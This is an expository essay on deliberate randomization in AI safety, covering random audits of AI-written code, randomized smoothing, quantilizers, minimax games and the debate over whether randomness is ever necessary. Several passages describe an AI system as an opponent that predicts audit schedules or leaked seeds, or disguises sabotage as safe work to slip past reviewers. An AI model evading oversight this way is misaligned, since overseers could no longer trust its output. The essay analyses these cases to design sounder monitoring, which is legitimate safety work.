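# Deliberate Randomization in AI Safety: Which Guarantees Need It

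## What deliberate randomization is and what it is used for

Deliberate randomization means letting chance decide what a procedure does, with probabilities set in advance. Auditors, statisticians and cryptographers have long relied on it. Several AI safety measures now use it too, including spot checks on a system's work and classifiers that label an image by voting over noisy copies of it.

Suppose a reviewer checks the outputs of an AI system, such as pieces of code, and has time to read one in five. The reviewer could read every fifth output, which is the easiest rule to administer. They could read the outputs that look riskiest, which focuses effort where trouble seems likely if they are good at judging risk. Or they could roll a ten-sided die for each output and read it on a one or a two. These rules take about the same time, but they differ in what the reviewer can conclude afterwards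 and in how the system, or a person directing it, could slip something past the reviewer.

Real auditors face a version of this choice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that human review is not keeping up. It proposes that independent auditors select pieces of research and question the people responsible, to find out whether anyone understands what the AI produced. The auditors have a limited budget and may pick work by its importance, by warning signs, at random, or by some combination of these.

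Suppose a fraction *f* of all the work would fail an audit, and failures are independent. Then *n* random audits miss every failure with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ and catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. At 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, which is why Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors rely on warning signs when failures are rare. Audits chosen by warning signs may well find more failures, but how many more depends on how good the signs are, which the formula doesn't account for.

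### The rule and the draw

In deliberate randomization, someone sets the probabilities, so they are known and can be used in calculations and shown to others. A lot of chance also enters AI systems without anyone choosing it, through sensor noise, mislabelled training examples or a reviewer's tiredness. A reviewer who starts at the top of a pile of outputs and reads until lunch may get through one in five, and the selection may look haphazard, but nobody set its probabilities. The outputs at the bottom had no chance of being read, so the reviewer will not find out if the system's afternoon work is worse than its morning work.

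A *draw* is the outcome of one random choice, as distinct from the rule that sets the probabilities. For example, "read each output with probability 20%" is a rule, and "read this one, skip the next three" is a series of four draws. Game theorists call a rule that always picks the same action in the same situation a *pure strategy*, and a rule that assigns probabilities to actions and draws one a *mixed strategy*. Similarly, in computer science, *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines a randomized algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic ones. In the reviewer's case, this amounts to rolling all the dice in the morning, writing the results on a card, and following the card as a fixed rule for the rest of the day. How much the randomness helps depends largely on who else has seen the card.

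Two mixed strategies can have the same audit probability (the chance that a given output is checked) but different effects. The reviewer can give every output a 20% chance of a check either by randomizing separately for each output or by picking one at random from each block of five. The block rule keeps the workload steady, whereas separate randomization leaves about a third of all blocks entirely unread (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But under the block rule, once the reviewer has read the second output in a block, anyone watching knows that the next three won't be checked.

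Computers usually make random draws by computing a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number, the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a supervisor who holds the seed can confirm afterwards that the reviewer read what the draws required. But anyone who gets the seed early can work out the draws in advance.

The last basic term is *commitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to a rule that the opponent can see. An auditor who announces a 20% audit probability and then skips the tedious cases has not made a commitment. Bodkin and colleagues propose a procedure with a small provision of this kind. After a first look, auditors may drop an audit they chose at their own discretion if they give written reasons, but they must carry out any audit that a random selection policy requires. If they could drop those too, the detection probabilities above would no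 longer hold.

### Four uses

The most obvious use of deliberate randomization is to be unpredictable to an opponent. Consider a computer's fast memory, which holds *K* pages of data. When a program asks for a page that is not there, the machine must fetch it and discard one of the pages it holds. An opponent who knows the machine's fixed rule for discarding pages can always request the page that was just discarded, so that every request requires a fetch. A schedule made with hindsight, which discards the page needed furthest in the future, would require a fetch only about once in *K* requests. So no fixed rule can guarantee fewer than *K* times as many fetches as the hindsight schedule. A randomized rule can reduce this factor to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*, as Ben-David and colleagues report, provided the opponent must write out all the requests before the first random draw. For a memory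 of 100 pages, this reduces the factor from 100 to about 5.2.

Randomization is also useful when there is no opponent, for *estimating an average that would take too much work to compute exactly*. If the reviewer reads 200 outputs chosen at random from a pile of 1,000 and finds that 10% are faulty, the true share is probably within about four percentage points of that. The precision depends mostly on how many outputs the reviewer reads and little on the size of the pile, so sampling saves the most work when the pile is large. Randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers, uses chance in this way. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common label. The copies (typically a hundred or more) are a sample used to estimate how often the classifier would return each label over all possible noise.

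Randomizing can also *spread a choice across options* to avoid relying on any single one. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will do badly if that estimate is wrong, and searching for high estimates tends to turn up such errors. A quantilizer, a proposed agent design, instead draws at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by estimated value. With *q* at 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. This limits how much the agent can favor an action because of a mistaken estimate, whether the mistake is accidental or planted.

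The most familiar use of deliberate randomization is *producing varied text*, though most people probably don't think of it as randomization. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even; at zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Some safety methods depend on this variation. For example, best-of-*N* sampling generates *N* answers and keeps the one that a second model scores highest, which would be pointless if all *N* were the same.

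A single measure often serves more than one of these purposes. Random audits prevent the audited party from predicting what will be checked, and they also yield an estimate of the failure rate. It still matters which purpose a guarantee depends on, because secrecy is essential if someone is trying to predict the draws but mostly irrelevant otherwise.

### What the opponent knows

An "opponent" here can be a person, an AI system, or the worst case a designer assumes. The relevant difference between opponents is how much information they can act on. Suppose a large pile contains ten faulty outputs, and a reviewer can either check every fifth output or check each output independently with 20% probability.

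An opponent who knows nothing about the review places the ten faulty outputs without regard to it. Either rule then has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one, so rolling for each output doesn't improve the chance. An opponent who knows the rule but not the results of the rolls can evade the every-fifth rule completely by keeping the faults out of every fifth place. The same knowledge doesn't help against separate rolls, because the chance of catching at least one fault stays at about 89% wherever the faults go. An opponent who also knows the results puts all ten faults where the reviewer won't look, and neither rule catches any.

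Designers can rarely keep an audit schedule secret for long, because an opponent who sees which outputs get a response will soon notice a pattern such as a check on every fifth output. Cryptographers assume from the start that the opponent knows the method. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from the nineteenth century, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. In a random audit, the equivalent of the key is the random draw that selects which outputs to check, or the seed that produces it.

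There is an awkward intermediate case, in which the opponent learns each draw after it happens and can react. Ben-David and colleagues distinguish three opponents for algorithms that answer a stream of requests, and measure the algorithm's cost against the opponent's own cost of serving the same stream:

- The *oblivious* opponent knows the algorithm but must fix all the requests in advance.
- The *adaptive online* opponent sees each answer before making the next request, but has to serve its own requests as it goes.
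- The *adaptive offline* opponent also sees each answer, and may wait until the end to serve the whole stream in the cheapest way.

Randomness does not help against the adaptive offline opponent. If some randomized algorithm achieves a given cost ratio against every such opponent, a deterministic algorithm achieves it too. The proof treats the exchange as a game between a requester (the opponent) and an answerer (the algorithm). If the requester had a winning strategy, it would beat every deterministic algorithm, and therefore any probability distribution over them on average, which contradicts the assumption. One player must have a winning strategy in a game of this form, so the answerer has one, and that strategy is a deterministic algorithm.

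The theorem does not apply directly to the reviewer, because it concerns algorithms that see each request in full before they answer. The reviewer cannot tell whether an output is faulty without reading it, and the system has to produce the output before the die is rolled. If the die is rolled separately for each output, a system that has seen every past roll still faces a 20% chance that the reviewer will read its next output.

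### Four ways to derandomize

Derandomizing means replacing a random procedure with a fixed one that keeps its guarantee. The simplest way is to *take the average or the majority* of what the random procedure would return. If a classifier with noisy inputs answers "cat" 80% of the time, the fixed version always answers "cat". This works when the outcomes can be averaged or put to a vote. It doesn't help the reviewer, because "read the first output" and "read the second" have no average.

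One can also *fix the seed*. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) did this to randomized smoothing in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They reset the seed before every prediction, so the classifier applied the same set of noise patterns each time and always gave the same answer to the same image. The patterns were still drawn at random once, but they did not change afterwards.

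A third method is to *enumerate every case*, which means running the procedure on every possible sequence of coin flips and counting or comparing the results. This is exact but usually impractical, since twenty flips require about a million runs and a hundred flips require more than 10³⁰. Some procedures, however, need far less randomness than they appear to. Suppose the task is to divide the 1,000 points of a network into two groups so that at least half of the links run between the groups. Flipping a coin for each point achieves this on average, because the two ends of any link land in different groups half the time. This requires only that any two coins be independent of each other, and ten real flips are enough to generate 1,000 coins with that property. A computer can therefore try all 1,024 combinations of the ten flips and keep the best division. For the reviewer, enumerating every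 case would mean reading every output, which sampling was meant to avoid.

The remaining method is to *use a generator the opponent cannot predict*. A cryptographic generator stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. The reviewer needs chance only to choose the seed, because the rest is fixed computation. The guarantee then holds only against opponents with limited computing power, and only if such generators exist. Proving that they exist would also prove that P ≠ NP. That question was still open in late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the odds of P ≠ NP at 96%.

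A fixed substitute for a randomized strategy can exist without being computable. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game in which a computable randomized strategy does as well as a player with hindsight, while no computable deterministic strategy comes within any constant factor of it. Where the aim is only to save time or memory, derandomization has recently made a lot of progress. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that randomness is unnecessary for computations with very little memory (growing only with the logarithm of the input's length), one of the results that Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Open No More*, singled out from a release of 722 manuscripts. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed within about ten days, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) noted in *Complexity and Lean*. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic method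 for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Aaronson notes that only a randomized algorithm had reached that speed before, and that the main ideas came from an AI model. Neither result helps the reviewer, who rolls dice to keep someone else from predicting the choice.

### Three views

Opinions differ on the value of deliberate randomization. Some argue that a good enough reasoner never needs it, because a random mixture of options cannot do better on average than the best option in the mixture. Others, drawing on the minimax theorem of game theory, argue that some guarantees cannot be achieved without it. Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness weakens a defence, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one favourable draw.

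## The view that a good enough reasoner never needs randomness

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that, as a fairly general principle, wherever a randomized method works, there is also a nonrandomized one that "delivers better performance but requires more thought". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an AI researcher who shares this view, quotes the remark in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. Jaynes's published wording, which Icard (2019) cites in *Why Be Random?*, adds that the nonrandomized method gets its better results from the same data, so it needs no extra information.

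*Worse Than Random*, an essay Yudkowsky published a day earlier, illustrates this with a push-button lock that takes four numbers, each from a choice of 20, which makes 160,000 combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it, while one that enters random combinations needs 160,000 tries on average. The advantage of random entry depends on knowing that the combination stays the same, so a failed one isn't worth repeating. A program that makes full use of this fact tries each combination once, in order. It needs about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000, whereas the random program has a 37% chance of still being locked out after 160,000 tries. If the lock changed its combination every second, entering 0-0-0-0 forever would be as good as guessing at random.

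The general claim is that randomizing can help only if some step of the fixed method does worse than random, and that anyone who can identify that step can usually write a better fixed method. Yudkowsky also points out that when a randomized search works badly, programmers adjust the probabilities it gives to each option instead of looking for a better source of noise, and that their random number generator is normally a deterministic program anyway. The essay allows exceptions for intelligent opponents and for cases where using all one's knowledge takes more effort than it is worth.

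### The convexity argument

To see the mathematical argument for this view, suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two software modules, A and B, exactly one of which contains a fault. Past experience suggests a 60% chance that the fault is in A. The reviewer therefore has a 60% chance of finding it by checking A, 40% by checking B, and 50% by tossing a fair coin to decide. With a biased coin that picks A with probability *p*, the chance is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which reaches 60% only when *p* is 1, meaning the reviewer always checks A.

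The same holds for any number of options. If a rule takes action *a*ᵢ with probability *r*ᵢ, its expected value is the sum of *r*ᵢ*V*(*a*ᵢ), where *V*(*a*ᵢ) is the expected value of that action. This weighted average cannot exceed the largest *V*(*a*ᵢ), so at least one of the actions is as good as the random choice among them. The argument also covers randomizing at many points, because each "action" can be an entire procedure. Icard puts it in terms of *convexity*: if the value of a mixture is never more than the average value of its parts, randomizing cannot be strictly better than the best fixed choice. Expected value under a fixed probability distribution meets this condition.

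The argument depends on the 60%, though. Suppose instead that someone who knows the reviewer's rule decides where to put the fault. If the reviewer always checks A, the fault goes into B, and if the reviewer always checks B, it goes into A, so the reviewer never finds it. A reviewer who flips a fair coin finds it half the time, wherever it is. The coin therefore does better than the average of its two options, which the proof seemed to rule out. The proof assumed that "check A because the coin came up heads" has the same value as "always check A", and this is false when the location of the fault depends on the rule. A reviewer who checks A with probability *p* can guarantee a chance of finding the fault equal to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is greatest when *p* is one half.

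The same arithmetic applies even if nobody is hiding anything, when a reviewer has no basis for the 60% and wants a detection rate that holds wherever the fault may be. So the convexity argument holds only if the reasoner has a probability for each state of the world and the state does not depend on how the reasoner chooses.

Committed Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty as probabilities, reply that a reasoner can assign probabilities to an opponent's behaviour too. Icard credits Kadane and Larkey (1982) with perhaps the most forceful version of this argument. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each should play paper, which wins 40% of the time and loses 30%, whereas randomizing evenly wins and loses equally often. If the opponent's three moves are equally likely, all choices do equally well, including randomizing.

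Bayesians apply similar reasoning to experiments. Suppose only one trait could affect the outcome apart from the treatment, and two of the four participants have it. Dividing the participants into two pairs at random puts both people with the trait in the same group one time in three, while an experimenter who knows about the trait can always separate them. Assigning people this way relies on the experimenter being right that no other trait matters, and many supporters of randomized trials doubt that anyone can know this.

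Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson is about how often a designer has a trustworthy distribution. In *The Power of Noise*, Steinhardt (2014) mostly agrees with Aaronson.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Some theorems seem to contradict Jaynes, because they give the randomized version of an algorithm a better guarantee than the deterministic one. Yudkowsky's example is the weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth, as presented by Blum in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* (1998). Each day, *n* forecasters ("experts") predict rain or no rain, and the algorithm combines their forecasts into one. It requires no assumptions about how good the experts are or whether their errors are related. The aim is to make not many more mistakes than the best expert, whoever that turns out to be.

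Every expert starts with a weight of 1. Each day, the algorithm adds up the weights on each side, predicts the heavier side, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

Let *M* be the number of mistakes the algorithm makes and *m* the number the best expert makes. The total weight starts at *n*. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After *M* mistakes the total is therefore at most *n*(3/4)ᴹ. The best expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and the total cannot be less than this, so:

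(1/2)ᵐ ≤ *n*(3/4)ᴹ

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives *M* log₂(4/3) ≤ *m* + log₂ *n*. Since log₂(4/3) is about 0.415, this means that *M* ≤ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*).

The randomized version keeps the same weights but predicts rain with a probability equal to the share of the weight that is on rain. If *F*ᵢ is the share on the wrong side on day *i*, the chance of a mistake that day is *F*ᵢ, and the expected number of mistakes *M* is the sum of all the *F*ᵢ. Halving the wrong side's weight multiplies the total by 1 − *F*ᵢ/2. The final total is thus *n* times the product of these factors, and again it cannot be less than (1/2)ᵐ. In natural logarithms:

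ln *n* + Σ ln(1 − *F*ᵢ/2) ≥ −*m* ln 2

Because ln(1 − *x*) is at most −*x*, the sum on the left is at most −*M*/2. Rearranging gives *M* ≤ 2*m* ln 2 + 2 ln *n*, or about 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*. If there are 16 experts and the best one is wrong 20 times, the fixed version is guaranteed to make at most 57 mistakes, and the randomized one at most about 33 on average.

The second bound is smaller because the randomized rule does better on close days. The fixed rule does worst when slightly more than half of the weight is wrong. It then makes a full mistake, but the total weight falls by only about a quarter, so the algorithm makes little progress towards finding the good experts. On the same day, the randomized rule makes about half a mistake on average for the same loss of weight. Blum describes this as diluting the worst case. The randomized rule does worst over a long run of days with only a little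 weight on the wrong side, and even then each expected mistake goes with a loss of about 39% of the total weight. Blum also shows that multiplying a mistaken expert's weight by 3/4 instead of 1/2 changes the randomized bound to 1.15*m* + 4 ln *n*, which is better once *m* is large.

But the randomized version doesn't learn anything extra. Its weights change exactly as the fixed version's do, because they depend on the experts and the weather, not on what the algorithm predicted. Yudkowsky compares its behaviour to betting on cards from a deck that is 70% blue. Always betting on blue is right 70% of the time, while betting on blue with probability 70% is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

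Suppose that, on an ordinary problem, a share *s* of the weight backs the heavier side, and that side is right with probability *q*. The fixed rule errs with probability 1 − *q*, and the randomized rule's error probability is higher by (1 − *s*)(2*q* − 1). Randomizing therefore reduces accuracy whenever *q* is above one half and the experts are not unanimous. Yudkowsky accordingly predicts that the fixed rule will do better on real problems, where the environment usually isn't adversarial, provided some of the experts are better than chance.

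Yudkowsky also objects that the two bounds are only upper limits. Proofs that one method makes at most 1,000 errors and another at most 100 are compatible with both making eight. That's true in general, but for weighted majority a real gap remains against an opponent. Suppose one expert always predicts rain and another always predicts no rain. Over 100 days, the better of them is wrong at most 50 times. An opponent who controls the weather and can work out what a fixed rule will predict can make any such rule wrong on all 100 days. The randomized version's bound is about 71 errors.

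### The copied coin

Yudkowsky then asks where this advantage comes from. Suppose a quantum device produces a string of random bits. The algorithm uses one copy to make its predictions, and the opponent who chooses the weather gets another. The algorithm is the same and its predictions are just as random as before, but the opponent can now work out each prediction in advance and make it wrong. With the two experts above, the randomized algorithm makes 100 mistakes in 100 days, so the bound of 71 no longer holds.

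The better bound therefore depended on the opponent not knowing the coin flips. Yudkowsky regards this assumption as arbitrary, since the analysis lets the opponent foresee every choice the algorithm makes except those from a random source. The assumption is odd for actual weather, which doesn't respond to forecasts of either kind. It is much less arbitrary for a reviewer who rolls the die only after the AI system has handed in its work. Experiments can also test which random draws an attacker can reconstruct, and the fixed-seed tests by Lucas and colleagues are relevant here.

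### How much thought it takes

Jaynes's "more thought" can take a lot of work. A current example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers how to estimate the chance that a model's output is catastrophic, given a detector that recognizes such outputs. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophic outputs is impractical if they are very rare. Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold together, each with a chance of one in a million. It would take around 10¹⁸ random runs to observe one such output. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three chances separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

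ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every neural network. Its "matching sampling principle" holds that every network's structure has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that an estimator can use to do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time. ARC hopes the estimator would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. So far, ARC has methods for a few mathematical problems, such as estimating the volume of the overlap between randomly chosen half-spaces. The explanation might be as hard for a person to understand as the network, and ARC expects finding it could take about as much computation as training did.

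Theoretical computer science has moved in this view's favour on the related question of whether randomness makes an essential difference to what programs can do in a reasonable time or with very little memory. Most researchers already believed it doesn't when Icard wrote, and OpenAI's October 2026 proof, which Fortnow singled out, addresses the low-memory case.

However, that result allows the fixed program a constant factor more memory than the randomized one, and lets it reread its input. Icard shows that randomness can still help when memory is strictly limited and the agent sees each piece of data only once. For example, an agent might have to keep guessing whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely, while remembering only its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time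 after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance after 500, because even the 99% coin will almost certainly have come up tails by then. A randomized rule also switches to 90% on tails, but on each later heads it has about a 3% chance of switching back. Its accuracy stays at about 77%.

More thought doesn't help here, because Icard assumes that the agent can work out the best rule without effort. The convexity argument fails because the agent has nowhere to store random choices made in advance, so it can't follow them as a fixed rule. A defender of Jaynes can reply that a good enough reasoner would have more memory. A fixed rule that counted heads and tails would indeed beat both of these, but then "good enough" has to cover memory as well as intelligence.

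### A smarter opponent who knows the method

Yudkowsky accepts one kind of case in which true randomness is worth having. In rock-paper-scissors against a smarter opponent who knows exactly how the player chooses, any predictable method loses, so the player should choose at random. The same sequence of moves can be good if it came from a quantum device and bad if it came from a program the opponent can run. Choosing at random makes the opponent's intelligence useless, but the player also gives up the use of their own. The random player wins only a third of the time and loses a third of the time, which is a good result only because every alternative does badly.

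The opponent may not need to see the rule. Icard notes that an opponent who is good at predicting people is enough, since a player who feels inclined towards rock then has some reason to think the opponent anticipated it.

Yudkowsky calls such situations rare and adds that anyone in one is probably beaten anyway. But AI safety designers often have to plan for them, because a safety measure may need to hold against a model that is more capable than its overseers and has read about their methods. If the reviewer checks whatever looks riskiest, such a model can make its sabotage look safe, and the better it understands the reviewer's judgement, the better it can do this. If a die roll decides what gets checked, that understanding no longer helps. The reviewer also has a better chance than in a general contest with a superior intelligence, because the model can only choose where to put the fault.

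The two-module example shows when this should change a Bayesian's mind. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a probability *t* that an opponent who knows the rule has placed the fault, and otherwise gives A its usual 60%. Always checking A finds the fault with probability 0.6(1 − *t*), while a fair coin finds it with probability 0.5 whether or not the opponent placed it. If *t* is above one in six, the fair coin is better, and no biased coin improves on it. If *t* is lower, the reviewer should keep checking A.

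## The view that some guarantees cannot be had without randomness

In the two-module example, choosing by a fair coin was better than always checking A if the reviewer thought the chance of an informed opponent was above one in six. Supporters of randomness make a stronger claim, that some guarantees are impossible with any fixed rule. A small game with unequal stakes shows how this can be true, and how a random rule can backfire.

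### One guard and two doors

A guard can stand at only one of two doors. The first has something worth 3 behind it, and the second has something worth 1. An attacker who knows the guard's rule for choosing a door tries one of them. The attacker gets nothing if the guard is there and otherwise takes what is behind the door.

A guard who always stands at the first door loses 1, because the attacker goes to the second, and a guard who always stands at the second door loses 3. A guard who never switches doors therefore loses at least 1.

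If the guard stands at the first door with probability *p*, the average loss is 3(1 − *p*) from an attack on the first door and *p* from an attack on the second. The attacker picks the door with the larger average loss. Raising *p* lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the guard does best where they are equal. That happens at *p* = 0.75, where the average loss is 0.75 whichever door the attacker tries.

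The result depends on the attacker not seeing the draw. An attacker who sees it always goes to the empty door, and takes 1 three times out of four and 3 the rest of the time. The average loss is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the fixed guard loses.

| Guard's rule | Average loss if the attacker knows only the rule | Average loss if the attacker also sees the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first door | 1 | 1 |
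| Always the second door | 3 | 3 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 2 |
| First door 75% of the time | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The fair coin does worse than the best fixed rule in both columns, so the guard needs the right probabilities as well as a secret draw. If draws leak, the guard should go back to standing at the first door.

### The minimax theorem

No random rule can get the guard's average loss below 0.75. Suppose the attacker tries the first door 25% of the time and the second 75% of the time. A guard at the first door then loses 0.75 × 1 on average, and a guard at the second loses 0.25 × 3, which is also 0.75. The attacker can therefore secure 0.75 on average even against a guard who knows the attacker's rule.

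John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way, provided that there are two players, each has finitely many actions, and one player's loss is the other's gain. If *L* is the average loss, *p* the guard's mixed strategy and *q* the attacker's, the *minimax theorem* is

min over *p* of max over *q* of *L*(*p*, *q*) = max over *q* of min over *p* of *L*(*p*, *q*).

On the left the guard commits first and the attacker responds, while on the right the attacker commits first. With fixed rules the two sides can differ. Here the guard loses 1 by going first and nothing by going second. With mixed strategies both sides equal 0.75, so neither player is worse off for announcing a rule, as long as the draw stays secret.

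The theorem also shows where the Bayesian argument and the guard's calculation diverge. A guard who believes that the attacker chooses the first door 25% of the time and the second 75% of the time expects to lose 0.75 at either door. Given that belief, always standing at the first door is as good as randomizing. But the belief is accurate only while the guard randomizes. If the guard always stands at the first door, an attacker who knows this will always go to the second, and the loss rises to 1.

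Outside games of pure opposition, a random rule can help one player by influencing what the other does. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one action gives the first player 1 more than the other, whatever the second player does. If both players move at once, the first player takes that action and gets 1. If the first player instead commits to the seemingly worse action, the second player changes their reply and the first player gets 2. Committing to an even mix of both actions brings 2.5, if the second player, who is then indifferent, gives the favourable reply. Shifting the mix slightly toward the seemingly worse action gives the second player a reason to choose that reply.

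### Replies to the convexity argument

Aaronson accepts the convexity argument for average-case problems, where the probability distribution over inputs is fixed. The disputed guarantees concern the worst input, with no distribution specified.

A puzzle about two numbers shows the difference. An opponent who knows the player's rule writes two different numbers on two cards. The player turns over one card at random and guesses whether its number is the larger, aiming to be right more than half the time for every possible pair. No fixed rule can achieve this, because a fixed rule assigns "larger" or "smaller" to each number, so at least two of any three numbers get the same guess. If the opponent writes those two, the player is right exactly half the time.

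A random rule can guarantee the player a better than even chance of being right. The player guesses "larger" with a probability *P*(*x*) that rises with the number *x* on the card. If the opponent wrote *a* and *b*, with *a* < *b*, the chance of being right is ½ + ½(*P*(*b*) − *P*(*a*)), which is above one half because *P*(*b*) is greater than *P*(*a*). The opponent can make the advantage tiny by choosing numbers close together but cannot remove it.

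Yudkowsky objects that the worst case amounts to a superintelligent enemy who can foresee everything except the random bits. Steinhardt thinks the opponent needs far less intelligence than that. Someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a somewhat better player can stop losing, on average, by choosing at random. Security services have acted on the same reasoning against ordinary human attackers. Korzhyk and colleagues describe software that helped police at Los Angeles airport place checkpoints and dog patrols, and a similar system that assigned US air marshals to flights. Both systems assume that attackers may watch the pattern of protection before they strike. It is uncertain whether they do, because undercover officers are hard to observe. For one class of these games, Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's best randomized strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium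 strategy when the attacker sees nothing, so the defender can use it without knowing whether attackers are watching.

Steinhardt also gives an example that involves no contest. A seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They can agree that the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of receiving it. The seller receives $450 and gives up $400 on average, and the buyer pays $450 for something worth $500 on average, so each gains $50 on average. They could instead bet on an event that both consider 50% likely, but unlike a coin flip, that would require each to reveal beliefs and trust the other's account of them.

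Steinhardt's argument about software is probably the most useful one for safety engineering. Programmers build large programs from components, each guaranteed to produce a certain output for any input of a stated kind. A component that works well only if its inputs follow a particular probability distribution breaks this arrangement. Nobody can tell from a single input whether the condition holds. The condition also restricts other components. If A calls B and B calls C, then C's requirement limits what A may send to B. A worst-case guarantee avoids both problems because it covers every input of the stated kind.

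Steinhardt mentions randomized quicksort. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item, the pivot, separating the smaller items from the larger ones, and sorting each part in the same way. If the program always picks the first item as the pivot, it needs about 50 million comparisons to sort a list of 10,000 items that is already in order. If it picks pivots at random, it needs about 156,000 on average for any list of that length fixed in advance. This is a worst-case guarantee, but a fixed rule can match it. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, needs fewer than 124,000 comparisons on every such list, so Jaynes's principle holds for sorting. The argument about components shows why a designer should want guarantees that cover every input, but not which of those guarantees require randomness.

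### Icard's two reasons

In *Why Be Random?*, the philosopher Icard sets aside cases like the two doors, where the state of the world depends on how the agent chooses. Randomness can obviously help in those cases, so there is little left to explain. Icard asks why anyone should randomize when the state is independent of the choice.

Icard gives two reasons to randomize. One is that time to think is limited. A goalkeeper facing a penalty kick has no time to form a well-founded view of the kicker's habits, so if the best option found so far involves randomizing, the goalkeeper should take it. With more time, the goalkeeper might well have found a better fixed choice, as Jaynes would predict. Most Bayesians could accept this modest defence of randomness.

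The other reason is limited memory, which was the difficulty for the agent guessing a coin's bias. In another of Icard's examples, a driver will meet 35 stop signs. Each has a 10% chance of a hidden police officer, a ticket costs 20, and stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K* in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but it requires counting. A driver who cannot remember earlier signs has only two fixed rules, always stopping, which costs about 28.1, and never stopping, which costs about 71. Skipping each sign with probability 10% lowers the expected cost to about 27.4. The driver has to randomize separately at each sign to achieve this, because a single coin flip at the start of the trip, to choose between always stopping and never stopping, would not do better than always stopping.

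The gain there is small. Icard gives an example with a much larger difference between methods with and without randomness, in which a restaurant owner wants to know how many different customers came during the year without keeping a list. The owner can randomly choose a formula that gives each customer a number between 0 and 1, always the same number for the same customer, and remember only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits don't change that number, and it tends to be smaller when there are more distinct customers, so 1 divided by it is a rough estimate of the total. Using several formulas makes the estimate steadier.

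No fixed method with so little memory can estimate the total closely for every possible sequence of visits. There are more equally long lists of customers that barely overlap than a small memory has states, so two of them, *A* and *B*, must leave the memory in the same state. If everyone on list *A* then comes in, the method gives the same answer whether *A* or *B* came first, but the true total is the length of *A* in the first case and nearly twice that in the second. Jaynes's nonrandomized alternative therefore exists here only if more memory is available.

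Icard also separates experiments meant to learn something from experiments meant to prove something to others. A researcher working alone may prefer a carefully balanced fixed design, but a sceptical regulator may look for a flaw in any fixed design and suspect that the researcher picked it to get a certain result. Randomizing removes that suspicion. Much auditing is meant to prove something to others, since the auditor has to convince people who were not there.

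### P versus BPP

Computer scientists make the question of whether ordinary computation ever needs randomness precise by asking whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are equal. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that a program with coin flips can solve in polynomial time if, on each input, it must be right with a probability of at least 99%. The exact figure doesn't matter, because a majority vote over repeated runs can make errors as rare as needed. Every problem in P is in BPP, but it is not known whether BPP contains any problems outside P.

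*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions the problem of deciding whether a long algebraic expression is zero for all values of its variables, which has an easy randomized method. Multiplying the expression out may produce far too many terms. A program can instead give each variable a random whole number from 1 to 10,000 and calculate the result. If the expression has 50 variables and degree at most 100, and is not identically zero, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma says the result will be zero with a probability of at most 100/10,000, or 1%. The chance of getting zero in three independent tries is then at most one in a million. The obvious deterministic alternative is to test 101 values of every variable in all combinations, which takes about 10¹⁰⁰ calculations. A proof that P = BPP would imply that a fast deterministic method exists.

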